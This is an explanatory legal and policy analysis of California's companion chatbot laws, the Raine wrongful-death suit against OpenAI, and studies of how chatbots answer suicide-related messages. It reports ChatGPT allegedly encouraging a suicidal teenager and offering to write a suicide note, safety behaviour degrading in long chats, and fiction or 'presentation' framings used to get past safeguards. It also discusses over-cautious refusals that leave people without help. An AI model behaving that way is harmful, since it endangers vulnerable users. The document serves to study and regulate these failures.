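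The parents also say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted. They say that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. In an amended complaint, they added that before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the company removed a safeguard that ended such conversations. These claims matter because a product liability case depends on how the company designed the product, and a single bad reply would prove little about the design.

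OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. It also said he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and that people he turned to had ignored him.

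OpenAI also raised legal defenses. It blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product and said its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The terms also required teenagers to have a parent's consent, according to Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, and OpenAI argued that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post, blocked the claims. The argument from the terms is unattractive because a suicidal 16-year-old is exactly the kind of user safeguards exist to protect, and few teenagers read terms of use.

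According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had no explanation for "the last hours of Adam’s life", when ChatGPT allegedly gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selectively from the chats. It filed the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them secret. The public has therefore had to judge the case mostly from the excerpts each side picked.

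OpenAI began announcing changes to ChatGPT on the day the parents sued, and Bonta and Delaware's attorney general wrote to the company within weeks. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that alert the parents of linked teenage accounts, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that these alerts did not always arrive. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes plans to predict which users are under 18 and move them to a more protected version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a later feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for the company to alert.

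The Raine case has moved slowly. On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered it coordinated with other suits against OpenAI, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the coordinated cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 and said Murphy had paused them until a trial judge took over. Coordination puts the shared pretrial work before one judge. Tech Justice Law, which is on the Raines' side, identifies the common issue in its *Case Update* as whether GPT-4o was a defective product.

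By August 2026 the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers and warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Microsoft is now also a defendant. More suits have followed, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced one in October over the death of a 15-year-old. In early December 2026 there was no public sign of a trial date or a ruling on the merits, so the Raines' claims about ChatGPT's part in their son's death remain allegations.

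### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

Under California law, Adam's parents must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, but not that it was the only cause. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) could make their negligence claim harder to prove. In that case, a California appeals court held that suicide generally breaks the chain of causation in a negligence case if the person understood the act and could control the impulse.

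OpenAI argues that Adam was already at high risk, had other sources of information, and received repeated advice to get help. If he would have died anyway, ChatGPT was not a substantial factor. The parents can answer that a person at high risk is also easier to push toward suicide, and that their son might have told them if ChatGPT hadn't talked him out of it. Neither side can know for certain what would have happened without the chatbot.

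Both sides' figures could be accurate, since the same transcripts can contain more than 100 referrals and 1,275 mentions of suicide. OpenAI's referral count is better evidence that a safeguard existed than that it worked. A referral probably does less good if the chatbot then continues the conversation, because the user may learn to scroll past it.

A death that follows a conversation with ChatGPT is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused it, because so many users are in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people of all ages. Some of them would die by suicide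 after talking to ChatGPT even if it had no effect on anyone, or if it had saved other lives. The transcripts matter so much in the Raine case because what the chatbot wrote, and how the user responded, is much better evidence of causation.

### Why safeguards fail

Companies train the model to refuse requests for suicide instructions and to suggest help. They also run separate programs, called classifiers, that score messages for danger and can block a reply. Both protections can fail even when nobody has switched them off.

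The best-known weakness of chatbot safeguards is that they get worse as a conversation gets longer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" over a long exchange. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

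One reason is that most safety training uses short, single requests, as *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) points out. The open-source models in that study responded safely 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but this did not reliably predict their later behavior. Their behavior probably changes because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it. At the third message, that is little more than the company's instructions, but by the three-hundredth it may include weeks of dark, intimate conversation, which can make a similar reply more likely than a refusal.

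OpenAI said that harmful content usually got through because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. A message that looks mild on its own can be alarming when read with earlier ones. Users also start new chats, so the current conversation may not include a worrying remark from the day before.

Users can also get around the safeguards by claiming to write fiction. Novels and plays deal with suicide, and a chatbot that refused every such story would be useless to many writers. OpenAI says Adam got past warnings by claiming he was building a character. The company treats this as misuse, but the parents could reply that a safeguard is defective if a 16-year-old can defeat it with one sentence. Researchers now include such excuses in their tests. *Beyond Simulations* asked chatbots harmful questions about self-harm and other subjects, then followed up with "This is for a presentation"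 to see whether the reply changed.

OpenAI has reported progress on long conversations, but its figures are hard to combine. In October 2025 it said its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long chats. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score above 95% cannot rise by half, so the second test must have been much harder, and OpenAI did not give its starting rate. The company also introduced short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one chat to the next, but it still called the problem a "difficult, long-term challenge".

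Adam's Law addresses the same weakness by limiting how long children can talk to a chatbot. By default, children may use a chatbot for no more than an hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not remember earlier conversations. For users aged 16 and over, memory may be on by default if the operator has effective guardrails, such as limits on long exchanges, against the "degradation" of its safety measures. The law doesn't count information needed to keep the child safe as memory, so safety summaries should remain legal. The time limits will have a limited effect, because a child can send many messages in an hour.

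### Tests of chatbot replies about suicide

The test most relevant to Bonta's statement appeared in November 2026. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions that differed, for example, in whether the teenager accepted an offer of help. One AI system played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot against 22 safety criteria.

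The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria. An added instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety cut the failure rate to 24.9%, and cut failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the instruction made almost no difference on the most important subjects, suicide risk and self-harm. When these subjects came up, chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time and to self-harm close to 75% of the time.

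These are mostly failures to notice and to help, so the figures don't measure how often a chatbot would give a child instructions. But they suggest that knowing a user's age, which much of California's law depends on, won't fix the problem if the chatbot misses the child's hints. An AI played the teenagers, although clinicians rated its performance "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. The researchers reached the chatbots through application programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies use to build models into their own products, rather than through the apps most teenagers use.

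That difference can be large. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in March 2026 with 30 questions about suicide. The researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its public website and 100 through its API, for 30,000 replies in total. Clinicians had already sorted the questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be.

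| Risk level of the question | Direct answers on public websites | Direct answers through APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

A direct answer can be harmless. Giving a crisis line's number to someone who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts counts as direct, and a bare apology and refusal counts as not direct, so the overall rates can't rank the companies by safety. The top row is the most worrying because clinicians thought those questions the most dangerous to answer. Even 4.6% is a lot for a product with hundreds of millions of users, although most never ask such a question. The higher API figure matters for children too, since developers use APIs to build characters for games and learning tools. The researchers added no safety instructions, so a careful developer should get a rate below 24.8%.

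Cantor and colleagues asked single questions and did not study minors in particular. In another 2026 study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of the chatbot's response. Of their ratings, 23.9% indicated a high potential for harm and 30.7% indicated best practice. Overlooking the risk entirely accounted for harmful ratings in only 1.5% of cases. But in 53.3% of ratings on confirming the risk, the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or in immediate danger, which a counsellor would normally ask.

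Excessive caution can also leave people without help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. It also cites research in which chatbots displayed crisis resources in lower-risk situations but missed more obvious emergencies. A company that blocks the whole subject would do well on a test that counts instructions, but it would not help a child who wanted to know what to do. Experts also disagree about the ideal reply. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

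Older studies tested models that have since been replaced. The 30 questions come from a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND, who also worked on the 2026 comparison. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, reports that his team collected 9,000 replies from three chatbots, all of which declined the very-high-risk questions. The chatbots were less predictable on questions of intermediate risk. Fortune (2025) covered the study alongside the Raine lawsuit and quoted McBain calling it a "gray zone" whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship. The review also describes earlier tests in which ChatGPT underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt, and one in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in the sample, regardless of how acute the case was.

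## Which chatbots and users the law covers, and what companies must do

California's two companion chatbot laws cover the same products, because Adam's Law takes its definition from SB 243. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people talk or type to in ordinary language. It gives "adaptive, human-like responses", which rules out a phone menu with recorded answers. It can also meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (seeming human, for example by having a name and moods) and by being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

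Almost every modern chatbot converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies, so most disputes over which chatbots the law covers will be about the meaning of "social needs," which the statute doesn't define.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot must be able to remember its users to be covered. Eichen and Leong (2026) treat the ability to recall past interactions as necessary in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the definition in California's SB 243 slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law because SB 243 doesn't mention keeping a user's history. If memory were essential, an operator could argue that the children's version of a chatbot no longer counts as a companion chatbot, because Adam's Law requires memory to be off by default for children. A court would probably reject this argument, since the system can still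 remember and a parent can switch the memory back on.

SB 243 has three exclusions, and they are narrow:

- A bot that people use "only" for customer service, business operations, technical assistance, internal research, or "productivity and analysis related to source information".
- A video game character that keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. If players can talk the character into other subjects, it loses the exclusion.
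- A stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant, provided it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

Adam's Law adds exclusions for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education and for employers that provide one to their staff. It has no similar exclusion for high schools, so a private school that gives its students a chatbot could count as an operator.

### Four products

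Character.AI clearly meets the definition, and ChatGPT almost certainly does too, because it can remember earlier conversations and many people confide in it. OpenAI could point to the exclusion for productivity tools, but its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent makes it hard to say that people use ChatGPT only for productivity. Legislators also named the second law after a ChatGPT user. Eichen and Leong expect it to capture some general-purpose chatbots.

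A homework tutor could fall inside or outside the law. A tutor that teaches algebra, redirects every other subject to algebra and keeps no memory of the student after she closes the window doesn't seem to meet a social need, and its maker could also claim the productivity exclusion. A tutor that has a cartoon face, remembers the name of the student's dog and asks how her day went is probably more likely to be covered. Developers often build such products by adding instructions to a general model, which can talk about anything unless they prevent it. A developer unsure whether the law applies could test how the tutor responds when a student types that she has no friends. The tutoring company would be the operator because it makes the chatbot available to users. It is less clear whether the company that supplies the underlying model is also an operator.

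A talking teddy bear that runs on a language model is almost always a companion chatbot. Its maker can't rely on the exclusion for speakers, because the toy is meant for a child to grow fond of. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) describes a separate law that bans making or selling any toy that contains a companion chatbot. The ban starts on January 1, 2027, according to KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* (2026), and expires four years later, according to the enacted section, which GovBuddy reproduces. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the ban as applying to toys for children under 16. The ban doesn't cover owning a toy. A company that keeps the online service running for bears it has already sold would still be an operator, with an operator's duties to the children who use them.

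### How a user comes to count as a minor

SB 243's special protections for children apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. Besides the clause on sexual content, they require the operator to tell the child that the chatbot is an AI and to suggest a break at least every three hours. Adam's Law deletes these duties along with the sexual-content clause, so the break reminders may also lapse for the first half of 2027.

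Adam's Law instead requires the operator to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to the enacted text in CalMatters. An operator that protects everyone may relax the default time limits and other settings only for users it actually knows are adults. The ban on expressing romantic interest would apply to all its users, including adults. That would be workable for a homework tutor but not for an app that sells adults a virtual girlfriend. Eichen and Leong note that many other states' chatbot laws protect minors only if the operator is aware, or should be, that it is dealing with one.

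The duty to choose has no start date of its own, so it seems to apply from January 1, 2027, six months before most of the protections that depend on it.

#### The age signal in an app

For apps, operators will mostly learn ages from the user's phone or computer. AB 1043, a 2025 law also known as the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems to send a signal about the user's age. Legislators amended it in September 2026 through AB 1856. In the amended text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the process works like this:

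1. The person who sets up a device enters the age or birth date of its main user. The law expects this person to be an adult or the child's parent.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. This knowledge carries over to the developer's website when the user logs in there from the same device.
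5. If the developer has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the signal is wrong, it must go by that information instead.

If a father sets up a phone for his 14-year-old daughter and enters her real birth date, the operator of a chatbot app she installs learns that she is between 13 and 15. She stays in that age group even if she tells the chatbot that she is 20.

The process depends on an honest answer at setup, so a 15-year-old who sets up her own phone can claim to be 19. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that considers AB 1043 unconstitutional, acknowledges that the law doesn't require age verification (EFF, 2026).

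An operator might learn from a chat that a supposed adult is in seventh grade. A single remark probably wouldn't be clear and convincing, but weeks of messages about middle school might be. The statute's examples involve age information that an account holder has supplied, not remarks in a chat. Under AB 1043, a developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for an erroneous age signal, so it has little reason to look for such clues.

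Many devices will also send no signal at first. Operating system providers have until July 1, 2027, to ask for the ages of people whose devices were set up before January 1 of that year. The law exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a license that lets others copy and modify it, so a teenager's Linux laptop may never send a signal.

#### The fallback for a web browser

A user can also open a chatbot in a web browser without installing its app. An earlier draft of AB 1856 would have extended the signal to browser providers and website operators, but legislators dropped that plan by July 2026, which EFF welcomed. Without a signal, a chatbot operator must rely on the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. The operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor" (Public.Law, *Health and Safety Code section 27001*).

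Bonta's department, the California Department of Justice, is writing the regulations that explain what a reasonable determination is. Its draft, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations*, lists several acceptable methods of age assurance. A company may estimate age from a person's face, voice or online behavior. It may use a cryptographic proof, which confirms that someone is an adult without revealing anything else about them. It may accept government identification if it also offers another method. It may not rely on the user's own statement, an age limit in its terms of service, or a payment method that minors can use. It must give adults it mistakes for minors a way to appeal.

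The draft also gives an example of how an operator might report its accuracy, in which the operator mistakes no more than 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds for adults. These numbers aren't legal limits, but they suggest that the department expects even a decent system to let in a fair number of older teenagers, which is realistic because a face changes very little between 17 and 18.

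The rules for browsers are stricter than those for apps, which seems backward. A website operator may not rely on a false birth date that a teenager types into the site, but if she enters the same date while setting up her phone, the law treats the resulting signal as actual knowledge, and the draft regulations let a company accept it as showing that she is an adult. The best defense of this difference is that parents set up most young children's phones, so one honest answer protects the child in every app. This helps much less when a 16-year-old buys her own phone.

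The regulations are not yet final. The department published a draft on May 15, 2026, and took comments until June 30 (California Department of Justice, 2026). SB 976 requires the attorney general to adopt the regulations by January 1, 2027, but in late November the department was still reviewing comments, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the regulations, and if it uses all 30, they will miss the deadline. The duty to make a reasonable determination still takes effect on January 1, so operators may have to start with only the draft as guidance.

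### The bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 1064, a bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that the legislature passed in 2025, would have set the strictest safety standard for chatbots when the operator knows the user is a child. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of a list of harms. The list included encouraging self-harm or suicidal thoughts and engaging in sexually explicit interactions with the child, so the bill would have covered written role-play, which SB 243 mostly does not.

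Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, the same day he signed SB 243. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes his warning that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. Newsom also argued that teenagers must learn to use AI safely, and that they can't do so if the state keeps it away from them. The bill's supporters, including Common Sense Media, replied that it would ban only unsafe chatbots for children.

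The disagreement is over what "capable" means. No operator can completely rule out a harmful reply, so the bill, taken literally, would have kept every general-purpose chatbot away from minors, as Newsom predicted. A court might have read "foreseeably capable" as something closer to "likely", but few companies would have risked their business on that reading.

That leaves open whether the bill was a bad idea. If no company can yet make a chatbot that reliably won't encourage a 13-year-old to hurt herself, it is reasonable to say that 13-year-olds should wait. But they would also have lost access to everything else the chatbot does, including help with homework, and the bill provided no way to weigh that loss against the risk. It would have made 17-year-olds wait too.

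SB 243, by contrast, requires little beyond disclosures and the suicide protocol. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Earlier drafts would have required independent audits and restricted the use of unpredictable rewards, like those in slot machines, to keep users coming back. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed.

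Adam's Law sets a standard between these two. An operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of harmful outputs, but a harmful output doesn't by itself prove that the operator failed to take them. The table shows how each standard would probably apply to two companies that offer chatbots to children.

| Company | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests carefully, but its chatbot once encourages a child to self-harm | Probably in breach | Probably not in breach | Probably not in breach |
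| Posts the notices and a suicide protocol, but never tests its chatbot with children in mind | Probably in breach | Probably not in breach | In breach |

The main improvement over SB 243, shown in the second row, is that Adam's Law requires a company to find out how its product interacts with children. Companies can satisfy the older law largely with paperwork.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

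After the veto, Common Sense Media filed a California ballot initiative on children and AI in October 2025, and OpenAI later filed a rival one. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into one measure, which OpenAI promised to help fund. They then abandoned it and pursued a bill instead.

California's legislature can't amend a voter-approved initiative unless the measure allows it or the voters agree, so the threat of an initiative can give lawmakers and companies a reason to settle before a vote. The business lobby welcomed the issue's return to the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (April 2026) opposed Padilla's bill unless it was amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The letter contrasted the legislature, where all sides "can have a seat at the table", with the ballot proposals.

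Assembly Member Buffy Wicks, who had written the age-signal law, introduced AB 2023 as a companion to SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes the two bills as part of the same effort. Wicks and Bauer-Kahan then joined Senator Steve Padilla as authors of SB 1119. In the announcement from Padilla's office, Wicks said they had negotiated with stakeholders for months.

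The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in May, and the Assembly passed a different draft 64 to 4 on August 31. The official digests in CalMatters show that the May version let families seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company, on top of compensation for the child. It also required every audit report to go to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary. A later draft added a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The final version, which the Senate also approved, dropped all three provisions. The unanimous vote in May therefore doesn't show how much support the stricter provisions would have had once companies began bargaining over the details.

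OpenAI supported the final bill, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Newsom signed it on September 10, along with 12 other bills on children and the internet.

OpenAI backed the law even though it is named after a boy whose parents are suing the company over his death. OpenAI already had parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so complying should cost it less than it costs a competitor starting from nothing. It had also seen the alternatives, AB 1064 and the first ballot proposal. Its support suggests that a large company can accept the law, but doesn't show that the law is weak. Adam Raine's parents called it a "serious and much needed step forward", and Common Sense Media supported it too.

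### What operators that admit children must do

From July 1, 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children in writing before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The CalMatters text lists the harms it has to consider:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm that is foreseeable in "a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
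- unlawful discrimination

The phrase "a reasonable child" could exclude distress that only an unusually fragile child would feel, but the law doesn't apply that qualification to physical harms, including suicide and self-harm.

The operator must explain how it tested for these harms and cite any public benchmarks it consulted, such as a published set of simulated conversations with teenagers. If it relied on public benchmarks alone, it must justify that choice. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. These documents could matter greatly in court. For example, a company would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable if its own tests showed that its chatbot often missed signs of self-harm and it released the chatbot unchanged. Companies might respond by testing less thoroughly, but an assessment with obvious gaps would also look bad.

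The limits of one hour per session and two hours a day are default settings, as are the restrictions on memory. Operators must also turn off push notifications for children by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a 17-year-old whose parents haven't linked one is limited to two hours a day with ChatGPT, even in the week before her exams. The daily limit covers only the chatbots under one operator's control, so she could then switch to a competitor's. The operator must also let parents block access completely for a child under 16.

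Besides outputs about sex and suicide, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is human or conscious, flattering the child excessively, discouraging the child from taking a break, or asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. Several of these rules target techniques that make a companion chatbot hard to stop using, which legislators had left out of SB 243. The rules will be hard to apply in borderline cases. For example, a tutoring chatbot that tells a struggling student her essay is wonderful may be flattering her excessively or encouraging her as a kind teacher would.

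The operator also may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child says about herself to target advertising. It may still show age-appropriate advertisements related to products the child showed interest in during the session, if it labels them and doesn't build a profile from them.

An operator whose chatbot is already on the market must have its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years after that. The auditor checks whether the operator has followed the law. The operator must publish a short summary of the results, and the attorney general also receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The enacted text contains two versions of the audit section, depending on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect, but the timetable is the same in both.

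Operators with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption makes sense for a startup with a dozen employees, which an audit could ruin. But it probably also covers most companies that specialize in companion apps, a type of app that did badly in the 2025 tests. For the next five years, auditors will mainly examine large companies, which already get the most scrutiny from journalists and researchers.

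### Keeping minors out

An operator can avoid most of these duties by not admitting children. It must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it doesn't need to assess risks to children, offer parental controls or have an audit.

Character.AI, whose product appealed strongly to teenagers, chose this course a year before Adam's Law existed. In October 2025, while facing lawsuits from parents, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, the same limit legislators later wrote into the new law. It said it would introduce age checks and still let teenagers make videos and stories with its characters. Adam's Law gives smaller companies another reason to end such chats for minors, because checking ages is cheaper than building everything the law requires for children.

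Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 to avoid a total ban on minors' use of chatbots, but Adam's Law still lets companies ban minors from their own products. Makers of general assistants probably won't, because they want teenagers as customers. Companion app companies are more likely to, and some teenagers would then lose something they valued. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence about minors, since the users were adults judging the effect on themselves, but it is a reason not to assume that excluding minors is harmless.

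The more serious problem is the child who gets in anyway. Suppose a 15-year-old enters an adults-only companion app on a phone that identifies her as 19. The operator doesn't admit children, so the ban on romantic interest and the other child protections don't apply to it. If a sexual role-play harms her, she seems to have no right to sue under Adam's Law, because that right depends on a breach of those protections. A case under Adam's Law would have to rest on the operator's age checks, and an operator that relied in good faith on her phone's age signal would have a strong defense. SB 243's suicide protocol would still cover her.

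## When unacceptable conduct is unlawful: the attorney general's powers

Bonta can call a chatbot's conduct unacceptable without proving anything. To win a lawsuit over it, he has to show that it was unlawful and that the law lets him act on it. That takes four premises:

1. The chatbot did what he accuses it of.
2. A legal duty in force on that date forbade it.
3. The operator is answerable for what the chatbot produced.
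4. The attorney general has a remedy.

An operator needs to defeat only one of the four to avoid liability. Even if all four were true, the First Amendment or Section 230 might still protect it.

### Proving what the chatbot said

Most of the public evidence comes from adults posing as children, or from excerpts that one side in a lawsuit picked. A chatbot may also answer the same message differently the next time, so an operator can call a bad reply a fluke. Transcripts from test accounts might show that the operator had no reasonable safeguards, but Adam's Law sets penalties "per affected child", so the attorney general would need evidence about real children to calculate them.

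Bonta can use an investigative subpoena to get that evidence before he files a lawsuit. *Government Code section 11180* lets the head of a state department investigate matters within its jurisdiction (Public.Law), and Bonta heads the Department of Justice. *Government Code section 11181* lets him demand documents and testimony and send written questions (interrogatories) (Public.Law). In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that courts can enforce such a subpoena even when no formal hearing is pending (Stanford's SCOCAL archive).

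If a company refuses a demand, Bonta must ask a superior court to order it to comply, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11187*. The company can be punished for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. It might object that the demand is too vague or, if he wants the chats themselves, that it invades users' privacy. He would probably meet less resistance if he asked for internal test results, complaints and content rules, which may also be more useful. An attorney general could have demanded Meta's rulebook, which the public saw only because Reuters obtained it.

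Bonta used this power in September 2026, when he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Records of chatbot conversations often survive. For example, Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

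### Finding a duty that applied

The duty can come from a chatbot statute such as SB 243, or from the much older and more general Unfair Competition Law. That law covers three kinds of business practice:

- An unlawful practice breaks some other law. The Unfair Competition Law "borrows" the other law and adds its own remedies.
- An unfair practice need not break any other law. California courts disagree about the test. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the practice's usefulness, while others ask whether it offends a policy the legislature has already adopted.
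- A fraudulent practice is one likely to deceive the public.

To challenge a sexually explicit text conversation in early 2026, Bonta would probably have had to argue that the practice was unfair, because SB 243's rule on sexual material covers only "visual" material. The operator would answer that legislators had considered sexual content and chosen a narrow rule, which a court shouldn't widen. It could also argue that the Senate would not have needed to ban explicit text in SB 300 if such text were already illegal. The Senate passed that bill three weeks before Bonta's interview, and Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026) described it as going further than the existing law.

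In the leading case, *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a court can't use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct the legislature has permitted. But the court distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to ban it. Nothing in SB 243 permits sexual role-play with children, and the law expressly preserves duties under other laws. Bonta's argument seems the better one, though a company could fairly complain that it had no clear warning of what was unlawful.

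An older criminal statute, section 313.1 of the Penal Code, might also help Bonta. It makes it a crime to knowingly distribute "harmful matter" to a minor, and the definition includes written material. An explicit role-play could well qualify, which would make the practice unlawful as well as unfair. But "knowingly" requires awareness of what the material is, and no employee reads most chats before the child does. The argument is much stronger against a company that has seen repeated reports of explicit chats with children and has not changed the product.

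### Who answers for the output

Since January 1, 2026, businesses that develop or use AI may not defend a civil lawsuit in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains. This limits a company's ability to defend itself by saying that the model, rather than its staff, wrote the offending reply in response to a user's prompt. The company may still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that it could not have foreseen the harm.

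It is getting harder for chatbot companies to argue that they couldn't have foreseen these failures, because attorneys general, journalists and researchers have publicly described them since 2025. Bonta has less need to prove causation than a bereaved family such as the Raines, because the state can get penalties under the Unfair Competition Law by proving the business practice, without proving that it injured anyone. The state generally doesn't have to prove intent either.

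It can still be unclear which company to sue. If a tutoring app runs on another firm's model, neither company can defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously, but each can blame the other. The app's maker is the operator under SB 243 and is the safer one to sue, but it may know little about how the model works and have no money to pay a penalty.

### Whether Bonta can enforce SB 243

SB 243 doesn't mention the attorney general. The enacted text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets a person injured by a violation sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum helps people whose losses are hard to value in dollars. An operator might argue that legislators chose to leave enforcement to injured people by giving them this right.

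That argument would probably fail. A breach of SB 243 is an unlawful business practice, so a public prosecutor can sue over it under the Unfair Competition Law. The remedies in SB 243 add to those in other laws, as do the remedies in the Unfair Competition Law unless a statute expressly provides otherwise (Justia's *Business and Professions Code Section 17205* (2023)). The California Supreme Court also read the Unfair Competition Law broadly in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998). It let a private company sue a grocery chain under that law for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute behind the claim gave the company no right to sue. Voters later restricted private suits of this kind, but not suits by the attorney general.

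Adam's Law supports the same conclusion. It bars private plaintiffs from suing under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of Adam's Law, which would be unnecessary if the Unfair Competition Law didn't cover violations of a chatbot statute. It doesn't bar public prosecutors from bringing such suits.

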